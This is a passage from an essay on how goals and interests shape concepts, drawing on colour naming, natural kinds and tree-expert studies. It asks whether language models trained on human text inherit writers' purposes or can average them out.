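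Categories that serve a goal, called goal-derived categories, also have a different internal structure from ordinary ones. Barsalou compared the two kinds in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985). Similarity to the average member predicted which items people considered typical of ordinary categories, but not of goal-derived ones. The best example of clothes to wear in the snow, for instance, is whatever keeps a person warmest, such as a down jacket, even if the average item is much less warm.

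Goals can affect ordinary categories as well as temporary ones. Barsalou found that closeness to an ideal affected typicality in both, and that the basis for typicality could change with the context. In a study by Atran that Lynch and colleagues describe, the Itzaj considered the wild turkey a "true" bird because it is beautiful and its meat tastes good, while American students chose small perching birds. The turkey still counts as a bird under either answer.

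Goal-derived categories therefore do have boundaries that depend on people's interests, but people seem to build these categories from ones they already have. The seller has to recognize a lamp before deciding to sell it. Once the goal is fixed, facts determine what belongs in the category. Whether a coat keeps a person warm at −20°C depends on the coat and the person, and a mind with no interest in warmth could work it out.

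### Where blue ends

Colour is a better test of ordinary concepts because, as *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* explains, people perceive a continuous space of colours, which each language divides into a modest number of categories. English has separate words for blue and green, but *Color naming in Tsimane'–Spanish bilinguals* reports that people who speak only Tsimane', a language of the Bolivian Amazon, tend to use one word for both.

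Many of these differences concern how finely a language divides colours. The two Russian blues roughly fit inside the English one, and the English blue and green fit inside the Tsimane' category. A mind with the finer categories can merge them to produce the coarser ones. Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018) found that more than a hundred languages each came close to the best possible compromise between a simple vocabulary and accurate descriptions of colour. Much of the variation between the languages was in how complex, and therefore how accurate, their colour vocabularies were.

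But interests can also move a boundary. Suppose a language has two words for a row of six shades, numbered 1 to 6. A listener who hears one of the words guesses the average of the shades it usually describes. If people talk about all six equally often, the guesses are most accurate when one word covers shades 1 to 3 and the other covers 4 to 6. Now suppose people mention each of the first three shades nine times as often as each of the last three, perhaps because the first three are the colours of ripening fruit.

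| Boundary | Average squared error, equal need | Average squared error, unequal need |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2 and 3 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When need is unequal, the better boundary is between shades 2 and 3. Shade 3 therefore changes category, although the shades and the listener's eyes have not changed. This meets the condition for a goal-relative concept in the strong sense.

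Real languages may do something like this. *Do we feel colours?*, a review that draws on work by Gibson, Twomey and others, reports that all known languages have more basic words for warm colours, such as red, orange and yellow, than for cool ones. It suggests that people need to talk about warm colours more. Twomey and colleagues (2021) estimated these needs for 130 languages and found that they vary, partly with where the speakers live.

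Perception could be a cause as well as need, since the same review notes that people can detect smaller physical differences between warm colours than between cool ones. Languages also divide colours in very similar ways, which *The color communication game* links to efficient communication within the limits of human colour vision. But those limits come from human eyes, so even if all languages put the boundary of red in nearly the same place, it might fall elsewhere for a bee or a camera.

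Colour thus comes closer than trees or fish to showing that an ordinary concept depends on interests. We should expect this if goals influence concepts most where things vary continuously. Blue shades gradually into green, but few living things are halfway between an oak and a pine.

### Three philosophers on natural kinds

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), the philosopher W. V. Quine asked why people's inborn sense of which things are alike should help them predict anything. His answer was natural selection, because creatures whose sense of similarity misled them tended to die before reproducing. This connects human concepts to the world, but only through what helped human ancestors survive. Quine noted that colour is very prominent to people but unimportant in physics, and he thought sciences replace the inborn sense of similarity with better standards as they mature.

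Richard Boyd thought a category is natural to the extent that it matches the causes that keep certain properties together, in a way that serves the explanations and predictions of a particular field. The members of a species, for example, share many properties because of causes such as common descent and interbreeding, even if no single property is essential. On his account, a category can depend partly on researchers' goals without being arbitrary.

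Medin and colleagues mention an example of how causes can lead animals with very different interests to similar categories. Ticks respond to butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off, and so distinguish almost exactly the animals that people call mammals. Ticks seek blood and don't know that these animals suckle their young, but mammals share so many properties that a tick and a zoologist can arrive at nearly the same boundary using different ones.

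John Dupré went further in *The Disorder of Things* (1993), arguing that there are many legitimate ways to classify the same things, each of which picks out real similarities and serves different purposes. For example, botanists of the time often put onions, garlic and lilies in one family, while cooks have good reason to class lilies separately, and both classifications are legitimate.

Wentworth could agree with much of this, because a discrete set of natural abstractions can contain categories that cut across each other. The disagreement is about how large the set is. If it contains a handful of ways to classify plants, finding that a language model has one of them is informative. But if it contains a separate scheme for every cook, botanist and landscaper, plus others that nobody has needed yet, the hypothesis predicts very little about which concepts a new mind will have. The tree experts'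 sorting suggests that one biological scheme is special, since even people with practical goals relied on it most. But the experts were all human, and the researchers had asked them which trees go together "by nature".

### Whose goals are in the text?

Any goals that a language model might inherit from its corpus are the writers' goals. A model trained only to predict text gains nothing from a tidy garden, but it learns that dandelions are weeds because gardeners write about pulling them up.

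To predict this well, the model has to represent the gardener's interests as well as the plant, so it has to learn something like the whole function c(x, g). It can then predict that the person with a lawn will complain about the dandelions and the person who sells salad leaves will welcome them. For such a model, "a weed to this gardener" is as much a fact about the world as "a plant with yellow flowers". The model can represent that fact accurately without wanting the plant gone, just as someone who never fishes can learn which fish an angler would throw away.

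This separation may not always be complete. Among the tree experts, the taxonomists made no goal-related groups, but they too rated weedy trees as poorer examples of a tree. They may have had their own reasons to dislike weeds, or they may have absorbed some of the standards of people who maintain trees for a living, without doing that work themselves. A language model could likewise treat a cottonwood as a poor example of a tree because gardeners do, even if nothing in its prompt concerns gardening.

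### What pooling many writers can remove

A corpus contains the work of a great many people with different purposes, and we might hope that these cancel out. Let s be how much the structure of the world leads writers to emphasize some distinction, h how much a purpose shared by all people adds to this, and u_i how much writer i's own purposes add or subtract. The average over n writers is

average emphasis = s + h + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_n) / n

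If the individual purposes are unrelated and average out to zero, the typical size of the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 writers, it is a hundredth of its size with one writer. The shared term h stays the same size however many writers there are.

For example, one gardener's hatred of dandelions disappears among a million writers with other opinions. But nearly all of those writers would say that holly berries aren't edible, because the berries make people ill, even though thrushes eat them every winter. In *Categorization*, Lupyan (2026) gives the example of an animal categorizing a new substance as edible. What counts as edible differs between species, but people usually say "edible" when they mean "edible for people".

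Individual purposes also don't cancel out if one group writes much more than another. Only a few thousand Menominee live on tribal land, so a corpus of everything written about fishing in Wisconsin would probably describe suckers as garbage fish.

Pooling can also reveal a pattern that no individual shows clearly. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, studied the colour words of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Individual speakers had no name for many of the colours they saw, and they agreed about few of the rest. But when the team pooled the answers, they found early forms of the colour categories common in other languages. The pooled categories were more regular than any one person's, but the regularity could come from the colours themselves or from the eyes all the speakers share. Pooling doesn't separate these two sources,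 because it reveals only their sum, s + h in the formula.

A language model does more than take an average, however. It also estimates who is writing, so it can learn the gardener's and the salad grower's concepts separately. Differences between writers help because they show how the boundary moves as interests change, so purposes that never vary are the hardest to identify.

Human writing still contains some evidence that concepts depend on the creature using them, because people write about creatures unlike themselves. A bird book may say that thrushes eat holly berries, and a biologist may describe which animals a tick will bite. From enough such passages, a model could learn that edibility depends on the eater. It would have much more trouble with a boundary that people had never questioned, since no writer would have described where another creature draws it.
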